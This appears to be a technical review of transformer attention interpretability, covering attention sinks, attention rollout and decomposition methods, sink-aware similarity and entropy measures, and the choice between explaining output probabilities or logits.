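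Attention rollout is one way to trace contributions back to words. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, usually giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) applied it to DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers. The product was very close to a matrix with identical rows. If this reflected what the model computes, every patch of an image would end up with nearly the same vector, and the model could not label individual pixels and estimate their depth, as it can. The paper attributes the mismatch to what rollout leaves out, such as value vectors, feed-forward networks and the actual strength of the residual connection.

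Ferrando and colleagues still multiplied scores across layers, but replaced the attention weights with their distance-based contributions. Modarressi and colleagues argue that multiplying any single-number scores across layers loses information, because a single number can't represent a vector's direction. For example, a word might supply half of a position's vector in one layer, but in a direction that the next layer's value matrix maps to zero. Multiplying the scores would still count that word as contributing to the value matrix's output.

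DecompX avoids this by keeping a separate vector for every input token at every position and passing them through each layer. It then gives each token a positive or negative contribution to the logit of each possible answer. These contributions add up to the logit only if the method also divides the model's bias terms, which belong to no token, among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues split each bias according to how strongly it aligns with each token's vector, but acknowledge that other rules are possible. *DePass* (2025) likewise splits the running state into components and follows them through the layers. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) instead works backward from a prediction in Llama 2 and keeps only the connections that contribute most, which takes a single run of the model.

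Even a complete split of this kind leaves out a word's effect on the attention weights themselves, because DecompX treats those weights as fixed and measures only what passes through them. Suppose the word "not" in a question makes a head attend to answer B instead of answer A. The head copies a vector from B, so B gets the credit, while "not" may get almost none for shifting the head's attention.

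*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) estimates a token's contribution by setting its value vector to zero, running the rest of the layer and measuring how much each position's vector changes. This accounts for the nonlinear parts without a rule for splitting them. But it leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged, so it would miss how "not" affects whether that layer attends to A or B.

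## What a large share on the first token means

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that, on ordinary web text, the first token in Llama-3.1-8B receives 71 percent of the attention but supplies only 14 percent of the attention layers' output. They list identical figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The gap is similar in the 1B model, where the first token receives 63 percent of the attention and supplies 24 percent of the output.

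A direct reading of the attention weights implies that Llama focuses mostly on its first token. Comparing ratios means setting the first token's share aside and looking at how each head divides the rest. Weighting tokens by contribution gives the 14 percent figure. To choose among these readings, it helps to know why the first token gets so much attention and what the model uses it for.

### The position matters more than the word

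The share tends to be larger in larger models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.8. These made up 46 percent of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. Their introduction describes the last result as almost 80 percent of the attention, but the head count only guarantees that the first token gets at least 63 percent overall.

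Which token comes first hardly affects how much attention it gets. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured an average attention weight of 0.563 on GPT-2's first token. When they erased the part of the token's vector that identifies the word, the weight was still 0.561. When they replaced the part that marks the token as first with the part that marks a token as second, the weight fell to 0.017.

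Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, fed random tokens to Llama-3-8B. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. By this standard, 99 percent of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91 percent had one on random tokens. The sinks disappeared when the text was a single repeated token, because every position then has the same vector and the first no longer stands out.

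In a model that reads from left to right, the first token also can't contain any information about the rest of the text, because it can attend only to itself (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026, *BOS Summary*). If the model always begins with the same start marker, that marker's vector is the same for every prompt. A head that puts 90 percent of its attention there has selected the first token, but it gets no information about the rest of the text from it.

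### What happens when the first token is missing

A chatbot that runs for a long time has to delete old tokens' keys and values to save memory. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues found that a model keeping only the most recent tokens worked until the first few tokens of the text were deleted. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, then rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens as well fixed the problem.

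This makes the first tokens look very important, even though they may add nothing to the output. Deleting a token removes both its value vector and its attention weight. The other weights then scale up, about sixfold in the first section's example, and heads that were writing almost nothing start to write a lot.

Barbero and colleagues saw a similar failure in a small model trained with a start marker always in first place. Removing the marker eliminated nearly all the sinks and raised the model's loss, another measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whichever token came first and had a loss of 2.70, so models don't need a special marker, though they can come to depend on one if they are trained with it.

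Barbero and colleagues think sinks protect models from over-mixing. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and too much averaging over many layers makes the vectors too similar to tell apart. Their argument uses an upper limit on how much changing one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit depends on the product of the attention weights along each path between the two tokens. In a model with one head per layer and a sink share of 0.84, a two-step path between content tokens has a product of at most 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.026. The derivation treats the weights as fixed, although changing a token could also change them.

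To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when they removed the start marker. That fits the theory, but removing the marker may have disrupted Gemma in other ways, as it did with their own small model.

Their training runs with different text lengths are better evidence. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed many, even though the total amount of training text was the same and the losses were similar. Over-mixing would explain this, but so would the simpler idea that longer texts contain more tokens that a given head doesn't need.

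### Why a fixed total produces sinks

If a head should write almost nothing at some position, it can put nearly all its attention weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. It can't lower all its weights instead, because they have to add up to one, and lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

Because of dilution, the sink must have a larger logit in a longer text to keep the same share of attention. To get 99 percent of the attention, its logit must be 11.5 above the others if there are 1,000 content tokens with equal logits, and 16.1 above them if there are 100,000.

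If the fixed total causes sinks, they should disappear when the weights no longer have to add up to one. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small models on 5 billion tokens. The models had about 60 million parameters, not counting their word vectors. In some of them, the researchers replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

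| Function applied to each logit | Divided by the row's total? | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ordinary softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |

In the middle row, which serves as the control, sigmoid attention still produces plenty of sinks when the model divides by the total, so the division is responsible, not the exponential. For the last row, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights to add up to one when they counted sinks, so small weights alone can't explain the drop in sinks. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoids without the division reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 to 2.5 percent. The loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 instead of 3.07.

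In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues at Apple also found that sigmoid attention can match softmax in language, vision and speech if the weights don't start out too large. They prevent this mainly by subtracting a constant from every logit. So sinks don't seem to be necessary for a good language model.

A fixed total isn't enough to produce sinks, though. Rizwan and colleagues removed almost all of the sink from a tiny softmax model, with about a million parameters, by changing only its training objective. Sinks probably also require a task in which heads often have nothing useful to add.

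### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax head can't do one simple task without a sink. Each sequence begins with a fixed start marker. One later token, at a random position, is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens after the marker, including the trigger. Everywhere else it has to output zero.

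Some real heads do something similar. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker.

The theorem covers models with a single layer and a single head. If the model's worst error is small enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, it puts nearly all its attention on the marker at every position except the trigger. This is because the head uses the ordinary tokens' value vectors at the trigger, so those vectors can't be zero. To keep them out of its output at other positions, the head has to give the ordinary tokens almost no weight there.

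The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the head gives some ordinary token a substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. Other tokens' vectors might cancel this one in a long text, but the model must also output zero for very short texts, where there is little to cancel it. The token's own value vector must therefore be close to zero.
2. Because the content is random, this has to be true of many different tokens. Some pair of them will differ clearly in one entry and match in all the others.
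3. Put each of these two tokens between the marker and the trigger in a text of three tokens. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens.
4. The model has nearly erased both tokens, so all it can write is some multiple of the trigger's value vector, which points in a single direction. The content has at least two entries, so the pair can be chosen to differ in a way that this direction can't reproduce. The model must get at least one of the two texts wrong.

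Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention can do the task perfectly with no attention on the marker. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of tokens instead of by the total, so all its weights can be zero at once.

The experimental results match the proofs. In sequences of 16 tokens, a trained softmax head put nearly all its weight on the marker at every position except the trigger, with almost no variation across 1,000 examples. A ReLU head learned the task about as well but put almost no weight on the marker at those positions.

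For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only a sink in at least one layer and at least one position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head put almost no weight on the marker, while others had strong sinks. Heads in real language models also don't have to output exactly zero, since other heads can offset their output. The theorem therefore explains why sinks are useful to a softmax model, but it doesn't show that every head that puts a large share of its attention on the first token is idle.

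The task also largely requires the sink to write nothing. The marker can attend only to itself, and the correct output at its position is zero, so its value vector must be close to zero. The proof can't show whether that is true of sinks in real models.

### Does the sink do nothing, or does it oppose the other tokens?

On the no-op reading, a sink absorbs attention that a head doesn't need elsewhere. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens.

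They also tested whether a sink has to add anything to the output. They gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was always zero, so it could take attention but add nothing. After training, 73 percent of heads had their sink on the extra key, and none had one on the first token. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the ordinary model. When they gave the extra key a long fixed value vector instead, most heads stopped using it, and sinks reappeared on the first token. This is good evidence for the no-op reading, at least in small models.

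Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink actively works against the other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has a cosine of about −0.2 with later tokens' value vectors, which have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. It should have changed little if those vectors did nothing.

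They also derive a formula for how the length of a head's output depends on the sink share, s. Let v be the sink's value vector and w the weighted average of the content tokens' value vectors, both after the output matrix. The output is sv + (1 − s)w, so its length is

‖o‖ = √(s²‖v‖² + 2s(1 − s)(v · w) + (1 − s)²‖w‖²)

The formula treats ‖w‖ and v · w as constant for each head, which fits most heads reasonably well. Suppose, for example, that v has length 1, w has length 2, and v · w = −0.4, so their cosine is −0.2.

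| Sink share | Output length | Output length with the sink's vector set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The output is shortest, with a length of 0.81, at a sink share of 0.76 rather than 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take this pattern as a sign that sinks actively suppress information. A head with a sink share of 0.95 would then have a slightly longer output than one with a share of 0.76, so a larger share on the first token doesn't always mean a shorter output.

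But the opposition between the vectors explains only a little of this. If v and w were at right angles, the output would still be shortest below a share of 1, at 0.80, with a length of 0.89. The effect also nearly disappears if the sink's vector is short. If that vector has a length of 0.2 and the original cosine, the output is shortest at a share of 0.97, where its length is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at a share of 1.

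The last column also fits poorly with the idea of suppression, because the sink's vector makes the output longer at shares above about 0.44. Most of the reduction comes from the sink taking attention away from the content tokens, as we would expect if the no-op reading is right.

The sink's vector changes the output's direction. At a share of 0.76, the content tokens alone would contribute 0.48 along the direction of w, and the sink reduces this to 0.33. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that this reduction is the sink's purpose, because many small weights on similar vectors would otherwise add up to an unwanted drift. They show that without the sink's vector, weak head outputs point in the same general direction as the content tokens. But this is almost inevitable, because only an average of content vectors remains.

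The rise in perplexity is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the opposition itself matters. The first token's value vector is the same for every prompt that begins with the start marker, so later layers may simply have learned to depend on it. Replacing it with a vector of the same length at right angles to the content would help distinguish these explanations.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Gu and colleagues show that a model can learn to work with a sink that writes nothing, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that a model trained without that option comes to rely on what its sink writes. The no-op reading is probably right about why sinks form, but it's too strong as a description of a trained Llama. Neither reading supports the idea that a large share on the first token shows what the model is focusing on.

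### Sinks that carry information

Other tokens can also receive a lot of attention, and some may contribute much more than the first token. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) tried to detect false answers from attention weights alone. For each head, they averaged the attention each token received from later tokens and gave the highest averages to a simple classifier.

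The token with the highest average was almost always in the prompt, usually the start marker. Tokens further down the list were often in the model's answer, particularly for math problems, and these were important for detecting false answers. The classifier also seemed to rely mostly on tokens with long value vectors, although its input didn't include those vectors. Binkowski and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and it didn't hold in every layer.

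It's debatable whether these tokens are sinks. Under the definition that Su and colleagues use, a token with a large share and a long, informative value vector is a token that the model uses heavily, not a sink. An analyst who discards every token with a large share could therefore discard some of the most important ones.

A model can also be modified to put information into the first token. Zhu and colleagues let the first token attend to the whole prompt at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. This raised average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting in each of four models. These gains are small, about the size of the variation between runs. The change also weakened the sink and shifted attention toward the prompt. In a model modified like this, attention to the first token could mean that a head is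 reading a summary of the prompt.

### Designs that change the accounting

Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to the first token may only move the sink somewhere else. When Gu and colleagues kept one token fixed in second or third place throughout training, the sink formed there instead. Designs that let a head write nothing without needing a sink avoid this problem, but they also change what a heat map shows.

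Suppose A and B are the only content tokens, and four heads of different designs all output the same vector, 0.114 times A's value vector plus 0.042 times B's. In the ordinary head, the first token's value vector is zero.

| Design | First token | A | B | Visible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Learned sink term in the denominator | none | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.156 |
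| Softmax with a gate of 0.156 on the output | none | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | none | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.156 |

A learned sink term, as in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4, removes the dark first column and leaves A and B as they were. The visible weights add up to less than one, so an idle head has a pale row. This is probably the easiest of the four maps to read correctly, if the plotting software doesn't stretch each row to the full range of colors. The proof about the trigger task doesn't apply here, because it requires the weights on real tokens to add up to at least some fixed positive amount.

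Gated attention is more likely to mislead people. The head computes an ordinary softmax average and then multiplies the result by a gate that depends on the input. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found in 2025 that gating reduced the first token's share from 46.7 to 4.8 percent in a model with 15 billion parameters. A single gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1 percent. Rizwan and colleagues did not see the effect in their own models, but those were thousands of times smaller.

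With a gate, the first column fades and the content tokens fill the row, whether or not the head is writing anything. In the table, A's square would be dark at 0.731, although the head writes no more of A than the others do. The old sink made idle heads easy to spot. If the gate is a single number for each head, an analyst can multiply the row by that number and recover 0.114 and 0.042. Some gates have a separate number for every entry of the output, so no single correction to the row is possible.

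Sigmoid attention also keeps the weights in idle rows small, and it makes each token's weight independent of the other tokens' logits. If B's logit rises by 1, A's weight stays at 0.114, whereas with a learned sink term it would fall to 0.107. The length of the text can still affect the weights. Ramapuram and colleagues suggest subtracting the logarithm of the number of tokens, n, from every logit, which gives a token with logit z a weight of exp(z)/(exp(z) + n). If n is the length of each text, a token with a logit of 7 gets a weight of 0.52 among 1,000 tokens but only 0.10 among 10,000.

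Some newer models have attention weights to plot in only a minority of their layers. Kimi K3, a model designed for prompts of up to a million tokens, uses gated attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, so an ordinary heat map can cover only about a quarter of the layers.

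## Whether keeping or dropping the first token changes the findings

An analyst who compares attention heads can keep the first token's weight in each row, or drop it and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that papers rarely report this choice. They tested nine language models and found that in 31 to 47 percent of cases, the choice changed the answer to a simple question about which heads are alike.

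### A comparison that reverses

Suppose three heads, P, Q and R, each divide their attention between a sink and two content tokens, A and B.

| Head | Sink | A | B | A after dropping the sink | B after dropping the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Q puts four times as much weight on A as on B, exactly as P does, but less on the sink. R puts as much weight on the sink as P does, but more on B than on A. Papamichalis and Ruane use three common measures to find whether Q or R is closer to P. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two rows and is 1 when they point the same way. The other two are the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

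| Measure | P and Q, sink kept | P and R, sink kept | P and Q, sink dropped | P and R, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | 0.969 | **0.996** | **1** | 0.471 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.032 | **0.019** | **0** | 0.193 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | **0.085** | **0** | 0.849 |

With the sink, R is closer to P by all three measures. Without it, Q is closer, and in fact identical.

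The reversal happens because the content tokens receive only 10 percent of the weight in P and R. These two heads have opposite preferences among the content tokens, but keeping the sink shrinks the Euclidean distance between them tenfold, from 0.849 to 0.085. The sink shares of P and Q differ by 0.2, and that difference counts in full, so P is farther from Q than from R. Dropping the sink removes the difference between P and Q and restores the distance between P and R to 0.849.

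Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the same reversal happens with any number of content tokens, as long as the sink share of P and R is high enough. In this example, the full Aitchison distance puts Q closer to P both with and without the sink, but that ordering would also reverse if P and R gave the sink more than about 96 percent.

A large sink also limits the measures to a narrow range. If two heads both put at least 80 percent of their attention on the sink, their cosine similarity must be above 0.94 and their Euclidean distance below 0.29, even if the rest of their attention falls on entirely different tokens. Papamichalis and Ruane compare this range to estimation noise, which seems too strong. When they repeated one of their analyses on resampled data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence computed with the sink included identified nearly the same heads as redundant each time. The small differences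 between heads are reproducible, but they are mostly differences in attention to the sink.

### How often it happens in real models

The audit covered nine language models and one vision model, ViT-B/16, whose special marker token served as the sink. The language models read 2,000 Wikipedia passages. For each head, Papamichalis and Ruane took the attention that later positions gave to the first 64 tokens, rescaled it to sum to one, and averaged the resulting rows into one. They then drew 50,000 random sets of three heads from each model and checked which of two heads was closer to the third, once with the sink and once without.

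The table shows how often the answer changed. Each range covers the three measures from the example.

| Model | Mean sink share | Sink share in the averaged rows | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (vision) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 17.3–23.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.08 | 0.43 | 30.6–33.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.28 | 0.69 | 43.2–44.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.52 | 0.74 | 42.4–43.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 40.3–41.3% |
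| Pythia-1.4B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 40.4–42.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 35.0–38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.82 | 42.5–44.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 44.1–47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 0.95 | 43.7–46.7% |

If the two answers were unrelated, they would differ half the time. So in the Llama models, knowing which head is closer with the sink kept barely helps predict which is closer without it. But a reversal counts the same whether the two distances were almost equal or far apart, so some of these reversals probably involve near ties.

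Before running any of the models, Papamichalis and Ruane simulated heads whose content was random and unrelated to their sink share. The rates predicted by the simulations differed from the real ones by 4.8 percentage points on average and by at most 13.

They had also predicted that both the sink share and the rate of changed answers would grow with model size in the Pythia family, a series of open models trained in the same way. The sink share did grow, but the rate of changed answers rose only from 70 million to 160 million parameters and then stayed flat or fell slightly.

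Other measures have the same problem. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) scores how well a head's most-attended tokens separate from the rest. The scores differed depending on whether the most-attended tokens included the first token, though the paper warns that the two groups of heads and texts may differ in other ways.

### What the averaged rows leave out

Papamichalis and Ruane averaged the weights with the geometric mean, which makes the sink look bigger. The geometric mean suits log-ratios, but it lowers the averages of tokens whose weights vary. Suppose a head's row is (0.4, 0.59, 0.01) at one position and (0.4, 0.01, 0.59) at another, with the sink listed first. The ordinary average gives the sink 0.4, while the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, gives it 0.72 because only the sink's weight stays the same. This is why the sink share in Pythia-70M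 goes from 0.08 to 0.43 in the table.

With ordinary averages, 18 to 45 percent of answers still changed, so the geometric mean didn't create the effect, though it inflated it in some models. For Pythia-160M, switching to ordinary averages lowered the rate for the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 44 to 29 percent.

A more basic limitation of both kinds of average is that they are taken by position, and the seventeenth token is a different word in each of the 2,000 passages. A head that attends to verbs and a head that attends to names could therefore have almost the same averaged row. The audit's "content" is mostly a head's tendency to attend to certain positions among the first 64 tokens, so its rates may not apply to studies that compare heads token by token.

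Changing the 64-token window to 32 or 128 tokens in three of the models moved the rates for the Jensen–Shannon divergence by only about two points. But all of these windows are short compared with the prompts people now give language models, and the largest model in the audit has only 3 billion parameters. Larger Llama models have a greater proportion of sink heads, so larger models probably have the problem too.

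### Why the content distance never changes its answer

The content distance, which drops the sink and compares log-ratios, gave the same answer in all of these comparisons. This is true by construction, because calculating the content distance starts with dropping the sink, so the calculation is the same whether or not the analyst kept the sink beforehand. Papamichalis and Ruane say so, and use the zero difference only to check their code.

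Any measure that ignores the sink would also score zero. This includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, if the analyst always dropped the sink before calculating it, and even a useless measure that put every pair of heads at a distance of 7. The zero score therefore doesn't show whether the content distance reflects what heads do. Testing that requires an experiment, such as removing heads.

The guarantee also depends on analysts agreeing which tokens are the sink. Some drop only the first token, while others drop the first four. Switching between these definitions changed 1 to 18 percent of answers for the content distance, with the most changes in Llama-3.2-3B. The Jensen–Shannon divergence on rows without the sink was slightly less stable overall, with 1 to 21 percent of answers changing.

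### The separator heads in BERT

In a 2019 study, Clark and colleagues compared BERT's 144 heads. For each pair of heads, they added up the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention rows over all the tokens in the data. They then placed the heads on a two-dimensional map so that similar heads were close together. The map showed clear clusters, often of heads that did the same job, and heads in the same layer tended to be neighbors.

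Papamichalis and Ruane ran a similar analysis on 512 passages of 128 tokens, with and without BERT's two kinds of marker token. They sorted the heads into four to eight groups by repeatedly merging the groups with the smallest average distance between them. The groupings with and without the marker tokens had an adjusted Rand index between 0.01 and 0.05, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means agreement by chance.

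The biggest difference was in the 68 heads that give most of their attention to the separator. With the markers included, one group matched these heads with an overlap of 0.87 to 0.92 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). Without the markers, the best overlap was 0.46 to 0.49. Papamichalis and Ruane conclude that the most prominent structure in this analysis is an artifact of keeping the markers.

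The 68 heads look alike because they all attend mostly to the separator, so it's not surprising that they stop looking alike when an analyst removes it. Clark and colleagues also tested BERT's attention to the separator in other ways. "Artifact" is too strong a word for the grouping, which would mislead only someone who took it to mean that these heads attend to the rest of the text in similar ways.

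Without the markers, the method may have put nearly every head into one big group. A single group containing all 144 heads would have an overlap of 68/144, or 0.47, which is within the observed range of 0.46 to 0.49. Such a grouping would agree with any other only at about the level of chance, which would be a simpler explanation for the low agreement. In that case, the method found hardly any structure after dropping the markers, rather than a different structure.

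Averaging would help explain this. A head that always attends to the previous word has its peak in a different column at each position, so its averaged row is nearly flat. The same is true of a head that always attends to the next word. Clark and colleagues' token-by-token comparison distinguishes such heads. The new analysis is described as following their method, but Clark and colleagues neither averaged the rows first nor merged heads into groups this way, so it isn't a direct test of their map.

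### Entropy combines two quantities

Researchers often use entropy to summarize how widely a head spreads its attention. Entropy is the sum of −p · log p over the weights p in a row, using natural logarithms. It is log n when n tokens share the weight equally and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it.

For a row with sink share s, entropy splits exactly into two terms:

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) · H(content)

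Here H_b(s) = −s · log s − (1 − s) · log(1 − s) is the entropy of the choice between the sink and everything else. H(content) is the entropy of the content weights after dropping the sink and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. The formula multiplies H(content) by the share of attention that the content receives. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, a follow-up about next-token probabilities, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) acknowledge that the formula is old.

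Suppose a head gives half its attention to the sink and divides the rest equally among ten words. The table shows what happens if only the sink's share grows, or if the sink's share stays the same and the rest goes to just two of the words.

| | Sink share | H_b(s) | H(content) | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 1.844 |
| Only the sink grows | 0.9 | 0.325 | 2.303 | 0.555 |
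| Only the content narrows | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.040 |

Total entropy falls by 70 percent when the sink grows, even though the head still gives all ten words equal weight. It falls by only 44 percent when the head stops attending to eight of them. Someone who tracked only total entropy would think that the first head had become more selective than the second.

Total entropy and content entropy can move in opposite directions. In the ten models that Papamichalis and Ruane audited, this happened in 9 to 47 percent of steps from one layer to the next. These percentages come from small counts, ranging from 1 of 11 steps in the vision model to 7 of 15 in Llama-3.2-1B.

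### Falling entropy during training

Attention entropy usually falls early in training. Researchers monitor it because very low values can accompany unstable training. Papamichalis and Ruane used saved versions of the Pythia models from different points in training to see how much of the fall came from the sink.

They predicted that total entropy would fall while the spread of the content log-ratios stayed about the same. They measured this spread as the Aitchison distance between the content weights and an even split. The prediction failed at the three smallest model sizes and roughly held only at 1 billion parameters. They then analyzed content entropy instead, and they describe that analysis as exploratory.

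| Model size | Fall in total entropy | Change in the spread of log-ratios | Part of the fall not due to content entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.78 | 57% | 30% |
| 160M | 1.55 | 72% | 53% |
| 410M | 2.11 | 85% | 70% |
| 1B | 1.58 | 16% | 95% |
| 1.4B | 2.01 | 42% | 79% |

In the 1B model, total entropy fell by about 1.6, while content entropy changed by only 0.07. In the 70M model, most of the fall came from the content. The paper's summary that most of the drop comes from the sink growing is therefore right for the larger models but wrong for the smallest.

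The two measures of content give very different results at 410M, where the spread of log-ratios changed by 85 percent but content entropy fell by only about 0.6 out of a possible 4.1. Tiny weights probably explain much of this difference, because they can dominate log-ratios but hardly affect entropy. Content entropy is therefore the better measure here, though the choice would be more convincing if Papamichalis and Ruane had made it before seeing the results.

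The percentages in the last column are calculated by dividing the fall in content entropy by the fall in total entropy and subtracting the result from 1. This ignores the factor of 1 − s in the formula, so they aren't true shares of the fall. If the head in the earlier example changed in both ways at once, total entropy would fall by 1.450 and content entropy by 1.609, so the part "not due to content" would be −11 percent. The follow-up paper has a better method, which weights the change in content entropy by the average of 1 − s before and after. In this example, it attributes 33 percent of the fall to the content and 67 percent to the sink. Since the weight is always below 1, the published percentages probably understate the sink's role.

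Other work supports the idea that sinks grow early in training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) trained models of the same design as Pythia-410M and found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. *S³* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, found that all of the fall in Pythia-1.4B's attention entropy happened in about the first 2 percent of training (roughly 2,900 of 143,000 steps). The first saved versions that Papamichalis and Ruane list for the 160M model are from steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. If entropy fell as quickly in that model, only a few of these versions are from the period when it was falling, and the analysis misses anything that happened before step 512.

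### Both choices can be right

Researchers can keep the sink to study how a head divides all of its attention, or drop it to study how the head treats the other tokens relative to one another. Papamichalis and Ruane call both questions legitimate and object to papers that don't say which one they are answering.

Two recent papers made opposite choices for good reasons. *Page-EntroKV* (2026) describes a method for deciding which tokens a model can delete from memory. The method uses low entropy to identify heads that focus on a relevant passage. A head that puts almost all its attention on the sink also has low entropy, so the method drops the first four tokens before calculating anything. Rizwan and colleagues wanted to know whether new designs get rid of sinks, so they kept every token. Total entropy also "catches sinks that move" from the first token to another one.

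Clark and colleagues kept BERT's special tokens when they measured how broadly each head attends, but dropped them in the grammar tests. They disclose the omission in a footnote and add that it made little difference to the results for most heads. A note like this helps readers judge whether the choice affects the findings.

For entropy, Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting the sink share and the content entropy separately. An analyst can calculate a single row's total entropy from these two numbers, but can't recover them from the total. The analyst should also list which tokens count as the sink. For models such as gpt-oss, which have a learned sink term and no sink column to drop, the analyst should say whether the visible weights are the original ones or have been rescaled to sum to one.

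## Whether to explain output probabilities or the scores behind them

Interpretability researchers often want to know how much one word of a prompt, or one attention head, contributed to a model's answer. They remove the word or head, or calculate a gradient, and report how much the answer changes, which requires a single number to represent the answer. The two obvious candidates are the probability of the predicted token and its logit, the score from which the probability is calculated. A probability is a share of a fixed total, so it can mislead in the same way as an attention weight, but there are better reasons to care about a token's share of the probability than about a word's share of the attention.

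### The case for probabilities

Software draws the next token from the probabilities, and training rewards the model for giving the correct token a high probability. Probabilities also have a fixed range, so a rise of 0.3 is large in any model. A rise of 3 in a logit could change the probabilities greatly or not at all, depending on how the other logits changed.

A word's probability also depends on the logits of the other candidates. Suppose three candidate words have logits of 4, 2 and 1, and a head lowers the second word's logit from 2 to 0. The first word's probability rises from 0.844 to 0.936, but its logit is still 4, so an explanation of that logit would not include the head's effect.

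Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make this argument with gradients. They study image classifiers, but the algebra is the same for next tokens. If x is an input and zᵢ is the logit of class i, the probability of class c changes with x at the rate

dp_c/dx = p_c · (dz_c/dx − Σ pᵢ · dzᵢ/dx)

The sum covers every class, including c. Taking c's own term out of it gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

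dp_c/dx = p_c · (1 − p_c) · (dz_c/dx − the rivals' average dz/dx)

The average weights each rival by its probability, so the gradient of c's probability measures how much more x raises c's logit than the logits of its most likely rivals. Lerma and Lucas also show that this one gradient is enough to calculate how x affects the training loss when c is the correct class, whereas an analyst using logits would need the gradient of every logit.

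### Confident predictions hide large changes

The factor p_c · (1 − p_c) is also the main weakness of explaining probabilities, because it is close to zero when the model is confident. The table shows this for a case with two candidate tokens.

| Lead in logits | Probability | Change in probability per unit of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

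Raising the lead from 0 to 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises the probability by 0.38. Raising it from 5 to 10 multiplies the odds by 148 but raises the probability by only 0.007.

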